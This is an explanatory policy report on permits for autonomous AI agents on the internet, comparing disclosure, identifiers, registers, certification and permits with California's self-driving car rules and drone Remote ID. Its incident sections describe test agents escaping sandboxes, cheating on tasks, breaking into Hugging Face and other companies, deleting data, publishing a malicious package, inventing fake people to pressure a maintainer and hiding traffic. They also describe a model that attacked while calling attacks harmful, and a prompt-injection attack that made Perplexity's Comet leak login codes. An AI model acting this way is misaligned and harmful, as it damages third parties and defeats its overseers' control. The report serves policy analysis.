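# Should Autonomous AI Agents Need Permits to Operate on the Open Internet?

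## What is an autonomous agent on the internet, and what would a permit for one be?

An autonomous AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on outside systems without a person approving each step. In an example from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot can help draft an email, whereas an agent can read a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it. On the open internet, the systems an agent acts on mostly belong to others, such as shops, airlines, newspapers and banks. A permit would be official permission to operate an agent there. Operating one without a permit would be unlawful, and the issuing authority could suspend or withdraw the permit.

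Consumer agents are recent. In March 2025, *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) described early products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. It judged their performance unreliable. Eighteen months later, such products were on general sale. Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*.

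### One errand, step by step

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for three nights in March, at under $200 a night. Before the agent contacts any hotel, her instruction goes to the company that runs the agent, where the model breaks it into steps: search, compare, log in, and pay.

The agent needs a browser, but not necessarily hers. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer, which lets it keep working after the user closes the app. Muse likewise runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off share of a larger computer. The browser on that machine requests a page from the hotel's server by sending a few lines of text. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, gives a four-line sample in *HTTP Semantics*.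 The lines give the page wanted, the name of the requesting software, the name of the site, and the preferred languages. The hotel's server also receives a network address to reply to, which here belongs to a data centre rather than a home in Chicago.

The user-agent string is the line that names the software. The term is older than AI agents, and a "user agent" here is any program, such as a browser, that makes requests for somebody. In the IETF's sample, the string is "curl/7.64.1", the name and version of a small command-line program. Google lists a longer string for agents that run on its own computers. It contains the names Mozilla, Chrome and Safari, as an ordinary browser's string does, plus the words "compatible; Google-Agent" and a link. Without those additions, it would be the same as the string sent when a person uses Chrome.

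The protocol doesn't prevent a programmer from leaving them out. An agent that passes itself off as an ordinary browser in this way is an undeclared agent. The programming site API Evangelist treats the user-agent string as an assertion rather than proof, because the sender chooses it. Signed requests are an attempt to supply proof, using cryptographic evidence of who holds the sender's key.

Once on the site, the agent fills in the dates and the number of guests, and the server receives the same form fields that it would receive from a person. Keverenge reports that, with the user's permission, a Dot can also fill in a login that she has saved in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager. Once the hotel's server receives the correct name and password, it records every click under her account. A correct password shows that the sender had it, but not whether a person or a program entered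 it, or what she had allowed the program to do once logged in.

A Dot in the United States can pay through a feature named ChatGPT Wallet, but the user still approves every purchase. She does this inside ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). An ordinary checkout page has no field for her approval or the $200 limit, so the hotel receives only a name, a payment and a booking. If the agent picked the wrong month, the hotel's records would look the same as if she had picked it herself.

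OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so a clerk in Lisbon who emails to ask about a late arrival could then be writing to software.

### Who is involved

Four parties are involved in the booking. The developer trains the model or builds the agent software. The operator runs the agent and could stop it. The user is the person the agent acts for. The website owner is whoever owns the system the agent is using, here the hotel.

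One firm or person may fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and operator of a Dot, because it built the agent and runs the cloud computer. The woman in Chicago is the user, but she also has a little of an operator's control, because Ortiz says a new view in the app lets users monitor, stop or redirect their Dots. If a travel agency licensed a model and ran its own booking agent for customers, the developer, operator and user would be three separate parties. A hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop is both operator and user, and the model's developer cannot turn the agent off. Google owns websites and also runs agents that visit other people's sites.

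A rule for operators would therefore bind OpenAI for its Dots and a private individual for the agent on their laptop. According to Kolt, the law has yet to settle how to divide liability for an agent's harms among users, developers and intermediaries.

### Agents and crawlers

Automated visitors were common on the web long before AI agents. Most of the familiar ones are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. ORF Middle East, a think tank, distinguishes agents from crawlers by purpose: a crawler gathers material to build a database, while an agent fetches what one user asked for and can use it to carry out a whole task.

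AI companies use separate bots for crawling the web and for acting on a user's request. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training its models, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to visit a page when a user's question calls for it. The *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, likewise sorts the bots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity into crawlers, search bots and assistants. Google added Google-Agent, its name for software that navigates the web and performs actions at a user's request, to its public list on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *google agent joins the crawler list*.

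The classification can affect whether software follows a website's opt-out. Many websites publish one in a file named robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to keep away from some or all pages. Google states that its user-triggered software generally ignores that file because a user requested the visit. OpenAI gives the same reason for warning that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User.

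That reason is clearest for a single errand, such as the Lisbon booking, and weaker for an errand with no end. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, watching several websites for apartments. The user asks once, and the visits then repeat without another request. A small listings site would find it hard to distinguish a few thousand Dots doing this from a crawler.

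### Access without permission

Anyone can currently connect software to the internet without permission. Under the IETF's standard, a program can request a page by looking up the server's address, opening a connection and sending the request. It doesn't need a licence, and no authority keeps a list of approved programs. The server's owner decides whether to answer once the request arrives. ORF Middle East attributes this arrangement's long success to norms of trust and openness, which lasted because search engines and websites both gained from crawling.

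The default covers only connecting. If an agent defrauds a hotel or breaks into its server, the laws of fraud, contract and computer intrusion still apply to the people behind it. Large firms must also satisfy regulators before they sell a product. Ortiz reports that Dots came late to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland because regulatory approvals took extra time. During that delay, a hobbyist in Paris could have sent requests to the same hotel with a home-made agent.

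Muse is an example of the default. Meta launched it, and Amazon, the largest online shop, objected afterwards. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, twelve days after the launch, that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant altogether and had then blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Shoppers who try to use Muse on Amazon now receive an automatic message about access by an unauthorised agent, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026).

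The block did not stop Muse from spreading. By late October 2026, a month and a half after the launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told investors that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it every day, according to the Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots worldwide from personal plans starting at $100 a month to its $20 plan.

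### Five demands, from mildest to strictest

People who want agents to "carry ID" or "have a licence" may mean quite different things. Five demands are worth keeping apart.

| Demand | What it asks for | Who decides | When | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling the other side that it is dealing with software, and for what purpose | The operator; nobody approves the statement | At each contact | A website may refuse the agent; the operator risks a penalty if a law requires disclosure |
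| Identifier | A label that singles out an agent or its operator, so that others can recognise it again | Whoever issues the label, possibly the operator itself | Issue before the first contact, display at every contact | Websites may limit or refuse the agent as a stranger; a law may add a penalty |
| Registration | An entry in a record that an authority or other body keeps | The registrar, who checks the entry and does not approve conduct | Before the agent starts, or within a set time afterwards | A penalty for failing to register, if registration is a legal duty |
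| Certification | A finding that an agent or operator meets a published standard | An assessor | Before use, and again after expiry or a major change | Loss of whatever depends on the certificate, such as insurance or entry to some sites |
| Permit | Official permission to operate | A public authority | Before the agent starts, with power to suspend or withdraw later | Operating is itself unlawful, and the authority can order the operator to stop |

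In the Lisbon booking, the hotel would learn from disclosure that a program was reserving the room for a guest. It still could not tell which program it was, or whether the same one had contacted it before. An identifier would let the hotel tell both, and it need not include anyone's name. A number is enough for the hotel to recognise an agent that made and cancelled forty bookings last week, and to turn it away. If the hotel wants its money back, it needs to know which person or company is responsible for the agent, and a register can record that.

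An operator could meet all of those demands with a badly behaved agent. Certification, by contrast, requires someone to examine the agent or the organisation that runs it, but in early 2025 an assessor would have had little information to work with. Kolt and colleagues compiled an index of 67 agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Fewer than 20 percent of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent reported an external safety evaluation.

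A permit, unlike a voluntary certificate, lets the state refuse to let an agent operate. An agent that lost its certificate could still book rooms at any hotel that did not require one, but if it lost its permit, it could not lawfully book a room anywhere the permit rule applied.

The table ranks the five by how much control somebody else has over whether the agent runs, which does not always match how burdensome they are. A legislature can make any of them compulsory, and a small operator might find a compulsory register with long forms more of a burden than a certificate it is free to ignore. A stricter demand also does not automatically include the milder ones. For example, a hotel could check an agent's permit only if the agent also presented an identifier that matched it.

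Any such rule also has to specify what each permit covers. An authority could issue one to Meta for Muse as a product, one to each operator, or one for each running agent. Depending on that choice, Muse in October 2026 would need anywhere from one permit to roughly ten million.

### The main positions

According to ORF Middle East, the AI search company Perplexity argues that websites should treat an agent visiting at a user's request as an extension of that user. Amazon's treatment of Muse rests on the opposite view, that an agent needs the website's authorisation as well as its user's. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) call for delegation that lets others verify which agent is acting, for whom, with what powers and for how long. They also want a way to revoke those powers. Some proposals Kolt reviews would give agents IDs that users and auditors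 could consult.

ORF Middle East wants governments to forbid agents from changing their user-agent strings to get around a block, and to penalise AI companies that override a website's stated limits. Supporters of liability would let agents operate without prior approval and make the responsible party pay for harm afterward. Supporters of permits think payment comes too late for some harms, so they want an authority to examine an agent, or its operator, before the agent acts.

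## Which harms would a permit have to prevent?

The case for permits depends on which harms agents cause and whether anyone could have caught those harms in advance. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fall into four kinds: agents being tested broke into real systems, criminals used agents in attacks, consumer agents made mistakes or followed strangers' instructions, and automated visitors raised websites' costs. Some of the five demands might have prevented a given harm or cut it short, while others would only have helped the victim identify who was responsible.

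### Agents that left a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to isolate an agent from the outside world. To measure the models' full ability, it left out some of the safeguards used in its public products. The most active model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

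OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scoring worked. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, though OpenAI could redact non-public details from their account.

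According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists more than 17,000 recorded events but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Since nobody intended an attack, a rule against malicious use would have missed this case.

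Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and made it public on 16 July. It did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had carried it out. It could have known much sooner that something was wrong, because one of its monitoring tools had flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced this to an earlier run of the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

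Disclosure would not have helped, because OpenAI could not announce agents that it did not know were on the internet. An identifier that the agents themselves had to display would not have helped either, since they were logging in with other people's credentials. OpenAI's network could instead have added a label to all outgoing traffic, although some of the agents' requests passed through other companies' services, where the label might have been lost. If the label had reached Hugging Face, the company could have found OpenAI's number in a register and called as soon as it noticed the intrusion. The call would have shortened the search for the attack's source and might have shortened the attack itself.

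Certification had a better chance of preventing the incident. An assessor could have checked how OpenAI responds to alarms. If a standard had required the company to halt such tests until it understood the alarm, the July runs might not have started. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An assessor would probably not have found the software flaws that the agents used, because several were unknown even to the software's makers.

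A permit for deployed agents would not have applied in this case. The main model was an internal prototype, and as far as OpenAI's managers knew, the company was not operating anything on the open internet. To cover this case, a permit would have to apply to testing. A developer would then need permission to run a capable model with its safeguards off, even on its own machines. The permit could legally require the developer to keep the model isolated, and the authority could stop the tests if the developer failed to do so.

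Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic traces all four to tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The break-ins involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

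The damage varied. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it identified the accounts as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

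The case for certification looks strongest here because the fault was so simple. An assessor who tried to load an outside web page from inside the test would have found the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. A network label would also have been more useful than in the OpenAI case, since the models didn't try to conceal what they did. With a label, the victims of the January break-in could have complained that month, about seven months before Anthropic found it. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, so if they ran one after another, a complaint after the first might have prevented the rest.

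A permit that covered testing could have required the same check of the connection. But the authority would first have had to decide who would hold it. Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular built the test, and either might have assumed that the other had checked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It ended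 every run within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

A disclosure rule forbids inventing supporters, and an identifier should reveal when one program is posing as several people. But AISI would have been responsible for both duties, and it did not know the accounts existed. The agent also sent some of its traffic through an anonymity network, which would have removed any label from that traffic.

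A permit that covered testing might have made no difference either. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests, and the institute describes its choices as common practice in the field. A licensing authority in July 2026 would most likely have taken its technical advice from AISI or people like them, and would probably have approved the set-up. Since the incident, AISI has required its staff to justify internet access each time. An authority could now make that a permit condition, but it would have learned to do so from the incident.

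In follow-up research, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an assessor who relied on its answers would have passed it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

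It's hard to say how often agents do this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, but that count combines break-ins with faked results and doesn't show how often either happens. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four. This suggests that such behaviour is very rare, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. The two findings could both be right if most of the 481 million transcripts come from runs that didn't combine a very hard hacking task with open internet access. A testing permit could apply only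 to tests that do.

### People who attack with agents

People who mean harm can use the same abilities. On 24 November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are packages built to let security staff test their own organisation's defences with AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

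The agency described a familiar kind of attack on old weaknesses. The agents changed its speed, scale, persistence and cost, but gave a typical attacker no ability that was not already available. A rise in attacks that use AI also does not prove a rise in attacks overall, since some attackers may only have changed their tools. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual report, officials had said that software makers were finding far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

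Imposing any of the five demands on the attackers would not have prevented these attacks. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it will not apply for a permit or declare an agent to its target. A permit law would add a second offence, operating without a permit, which prosecutors might find easier to prove than the intrusion. They would still have to find the operator, and whether anyone can detect an undeclared agent is a question of enforcement.

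Rules could have more effect on the attackers' suppliers. When an attacker uses a commercial model through a reseller, the requests still reach the developer's servers under a customer's account. If an identifier tied each agent's actions to that account, the developer could trace a victim's complaint to the reseller and close the account, cutting the attack short. When an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no account to close and can't recall the copy.

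Restrictions can also burden the victim of an attack, as they did in the Hugging Face case. The company's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters rejected the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. A permit system that refused approval to any agent capable of hacking would similarly hinder every security team that has to probe a system on somebody else's network, so it would need a separate category for them.

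### Mistakes and hidden instructions

Many people now have an agent that can spend their money. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including fees, without checking with him first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before placing an order.

Fowler would still have lost his money if the grocer had known the customer was software, or if the agent had carried an ID number or its operator had been listed in a register, because the shop received a valid order from a real account. Certification might have helped, because an assessor can give an agent a thousand shopping tasks and count how often it pays without asking. Somebody would then have to decide what rate is acceptable for groceries and whether the same rate is acceptable for flights. A permit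 would make that decision legally binding. That is a heavy requirement for preventing a $31 loss, and the user may be better served by a refund, which is a matter of liability.

Manipulation by outsiders is a more serious problem. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an order. This is known as prompt injection. In August 2025 researchers at the browser maker Brave demonstrated it on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's mailbox and posted both in a public reply, where a stranger could have used them to take over the account. The researchers used their own accounts, and they did not show that criminals were using the attack.

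Disclosure, identifiers and registers give a website information about the agent, but the user of a manipulated agent needs protection from the website or from whoever wrote on it. A declared agent might be easier to attack, because a dishonest site could show the hidden instructions only to visitors that identify themselves as agents and show an innocent page to everyone else, including investigators. After the theft, the victim's bank could use an identifier to trace the victim's own agent, but not whoever wrote the comment.

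That author could also be an AI agent. UK AISI reports that an agent in the AISI incident tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Both the manipulating agent and the manipulated one could hold valid permits.

An assessor can attack an agent with known tricks before release and measure how many succeed. This testing would probably stop the crude ones. It is less informative about tricks invented later, and developers change the underlying models often, so a certificate could soon be out of date.

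The power to suspend a permit matters more in this case than the initial examination. When one shopper's agent buys the wrong eggs, only that shopper is affected, but millions of copies of a popular agent share the same flaw. If someone found a way to make Muse hand over login codes, an authority could order Meta to stop the whole service until it fixed the flaw. Meta runs the agents on its own computers, so it could also do this without an order. The permit would make a difference if Meta hesitated, for example because the flaw was disputed and a shutdown would be expensive.

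### Load and cost for websites

Even an agent that makes no mistakes uses the servers of the websites it visits. The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs produced 51 percent of web traffic in 2024, the first time in a decade that they had produced more than people did. It attributed 37 percent of all traffic to malicious bots. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates. It also measures traffic to the sites it protects, whose owners may have bought protection because they had a bot problem.

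In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of its page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps temporary copies of these close to its readers. Bots also request obscure pages, which have to come from the central data centres. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by half since January 2024, which it attributed largely to programs that collect material for AI models.

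Those programs are crawlers, not agents acting for a user. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which handles requests to a large share of the world's websites, attributed about 80 percent of AI companies' crawling over the preceding year to collecting training data, 18 percent to search and 2 percent to visits at a user's request. A permit requirement that covered agents but not crawlers would therefore have done almost nothing for Wikimedia.

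The 2 percent is probably too low by now, because Cloudflare published it a year before Muse and Dots existed. Agents can produce a heavy load. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents sent so many requests to the company's internal store of software packages that the store stopped working. Ordinary errands, with no fraud or mistake involved, could also add up. If 5,000 people each told an agent to check one apartment site every hour, the site would receive 120,000 visits a day.

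The milder requirements do more than the strict ones to prevent this harm. Disclosure would let the site count its automated visitors and send them a plain page without pictures, which costs less to serve. With an identifier for the operator, the site could see that most of the 120,000 visits came from one company and limit them, or ask the company to check once an hour on behalf of all its users. With a register, the site could look up the company's address and bill it. A permit would reduce the load only if it capped how often an agent may visit a site, and the right cap for a small listings site would be far too low for Amazon. A site's owner is better placed than a public authority to set that cap.

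## How do permits for test vehicles work, and does the comparison hold?

Permits for self-driving cars are the nearest existing model for an agent permit. Like AI agents, these cars act without a person approving each move, among strangers who never agreed to take part. California regulates them under a 2012 statute. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised a stricter version of its rules on 28 April 2026.

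California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* together prohibit anyone from operating a car in autonomous mode on a public road without a permit. The permit goes to the manufacturer, which can be a carmaker, a developer of self-driving technology, or a person who fits such technology to an existing car.

### Three permits

Before testing on public roads, a manufacturer must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and conclude on reasonable grounds that the cars are safe enough to test there. It then applies for a permit to test with a driver. The fee is $3,600 for up to ten cars. The manufacturer lists each car's number plate, identification number and software version, and signs the list under penalty of perjury. It must also show that it could pay $5 million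 in damages to victims, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. This requirement is in addition to the permit, though some people would require insurance instead of a permit.

The application includes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts, but the manufacturer does the testing. While the permit lasts, a trained test driver sits in every car, ready to take over immediately. Members of the public may ride along, but the manufacturer can't charge them.

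The next permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. To get it, the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver, or 500,000 for a heavy truck. The miles must be spread throughout the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the manufacturer built the system. Remote staff take over part of the absent driver's job and must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. The manufacturer must direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. It also tells local authorities which roads it will use and when.

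Deployment, meaning ordinary use outside a test programme, needs a third permit. For driverless cars, the manufacturer must complete another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their design domain. The DMV must also be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. A testing permit expires after two years unless the DMV renews it, while a deployment permit has no expiry date. Covington notes that a robotaxi company must also meet the state utilities commission's separate rules.

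Manufacturers need fresh approval for some later changes, including a new type of road, a new area, different hours, a new model of car, or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. Software updates are not on the list, and manufacturers must update deployed cars when safety requires it. But a manufacturer may not add undisclosed self-driving functions, and the DMV can suspend its permit immediately if it does.

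### Reports and the power to suspend

After a crash in California, the manufacturer must send the DMV the same full report it sends to the federal road safety regulator, by the federal deadline. A recorder in the car saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the impact, and the manufacturer keeps the data for three years.

Manufacturers that test cars also file monthly reports of lesser events: test drivers taking over because the system failed, driverless cars getting stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed and slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. A separate monthly report gives the miles that each car drove itself, so the DMV can work out how often these events happen per mile. Once cars are deployed, the mileage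 report becomes quarterly.

The DMV also gets information from police officers. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice that identifies the car by its plate. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

If the DMV finds an unreasonable risk, it can restrict a permit instead of suspending it. It might order fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person in the vehicle. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days before suspending a deployment permit. It can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

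### Cruise, October 2023

The DMV used this power, under an earlier version of the rules, against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what happened. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian on a crossing, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and moved about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the car pulled over because it had detected a collision. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that it had not detected the woman underneath.

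Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. The DMV wrote that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. According to Luu's *Cruise report*, Cruise employees later told Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to review the affair, that they had played the whole video, but that in all but one meeting, internet trouble may have kept regulators from seeing all of it. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) adds that staff had debated whether to show the full video, and decided to do so to avoid an accusation of "hiding the ball". The two accounts are compatible if the connection failed. In both, nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words that the car had dragged the woman.

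The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver and that the suspension had no end date.

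Other penalties came later. In November 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a trial while the company keeps to the terms. The utilities commission fined it $112,500. Cruise resumed testing in Arizona. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and resources they would need. The suspension may have contributed to that decision, but GM did not give it as the reason.

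The advance checks did not prevent the injury. Cruise held every permit it needed, and a reviewer could easily have approved of a car pulling over after a crash, since that is usually the right thing to do. The permit was useful afterwards because it let the DMV take Cruise's driverless cars off the road without going to court or proving that the second movement had made the injuries worse. The DMV only had to find that it "may have" done so.

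The case also exposes a weakness in the system, because the DMV depended on Cruise for information and might have learned about the dragging much later without the other agency. With agents, the operator may not know what happened, so a duty to report would achieve little without a duty to monitor. Cruise's staff had the full video by the morning after the crash, whereas OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

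### Drones and Remote ID

Drones resemble agents more than cars do in that they are cheap and many of their operators are hobbyists. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register all but the lightest recreational drones, but it doesn't require hobbyists to complete 50,000 test miles. A drone that needs registration generally also needs Remote ID, a short-range radio signal that carries an identifier and the positions of the drone and its controller or take-off point. StateScoop's *For unauthorized drone investigations, law enforcement needs help with ‘remote ID’* calls Remote ID a "digital license plate".

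The FAA wants the signal to help police find people who fly dangerously or in prohibited places. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*. The report found that the police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. According to GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety*, local police may lack the equipment to receive the signal, and the FAA had not developed guidance for them. Police may have learned more since then.

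It is less clear how many owners comply. GAO set out to assess how police could use Remote ID and what limits the technology has, not to count the drones that broadcast. Police records would not provide the number either, because an officer without a receiver can't tell whether a drone complies.

An identifier for agents would have an advantage here, because a website already receives and reads every request an agent sends and would need only extra software to check a label. But the drone case suggests that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves should not neglect the websites that are supposed to use the identifiers, because a small hotel in Lisbon may know as little about them as the police forces knew about Remote ID.

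### A test, a collision, a mile and a number plate

A legislator who wanted to copy California's rules would first have to decide what counts as a test. California requires permits for testing on public roads but not on private tracks. A literal copy would regulate agents on real websites and ignore agents in sandboxes. It would have covered the UK AISI exercise but not the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, because both companies believed their agents were in sandboxes. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, a rule would also have to cover the barriers that keep agents inside the sandbox.

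A test driver's role is easier to reproduce for an agent that shops than for one that hacks. A tester can watch an agent book the Lisbon hotel and stop it before it pays. But California puts a driver in each car, and assigning a person to each agent on OpenAI's message board would have taken about 1,200 people, or a monitoring program with the power to stop the agents.

A collision between cars is a physical event that usually leaves a victim or a witness. An agent's mistake may look like the user's own, as in the Lisbon booking. A reporting rule would therefore need a list of events that the operator can find in its own logs. For example, the list could include:

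- a login with credentials that the user did not supply
- a payment above the user's limit
- deletion or publication of somebody else's data
- any contact with an outside system during a test that was supposed to be closed.

The definition of hard braking suggests how to handle near misses. An operator could count the times a user stopped the agent in the middle of a task or cancelled its purchase within ten minutes. Neither proves a fault, just as a car may brake hard for a good reason, but a sudden rise would be worth investigating. As the equivalent of the crash recorder, the operator would keep a log of the agent's actions for a fixed period. If the log contained the user's email, it would reveal much more than 30 seconds of sensor data.

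Mileage is the hardest of these elements to apply to AI agents. One task might be a single page visit and another ten hours of work, so a rate of incidents per task would be hard to interpret. An operator could also lower its incident rate by adding thousands of easy tasks. Misbehaviour that is very rare across all tasks may be common in one kind of task, as it was in AISI's hacking exercise. A useful report would count risky actions separately, such as payments, logins and messages to strangers.

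The 50,000-mile threshold would also be much easier for software to meet. With more than 3 million weekly users, Muse would pass 50,000 tasks in under three hours. California's requirement that the miles cover the whole design domain would matter more than the total. For an agent, this could mean a minimum number of tests on each kind of site where it may act, including some tests on pages with hidden instructions.

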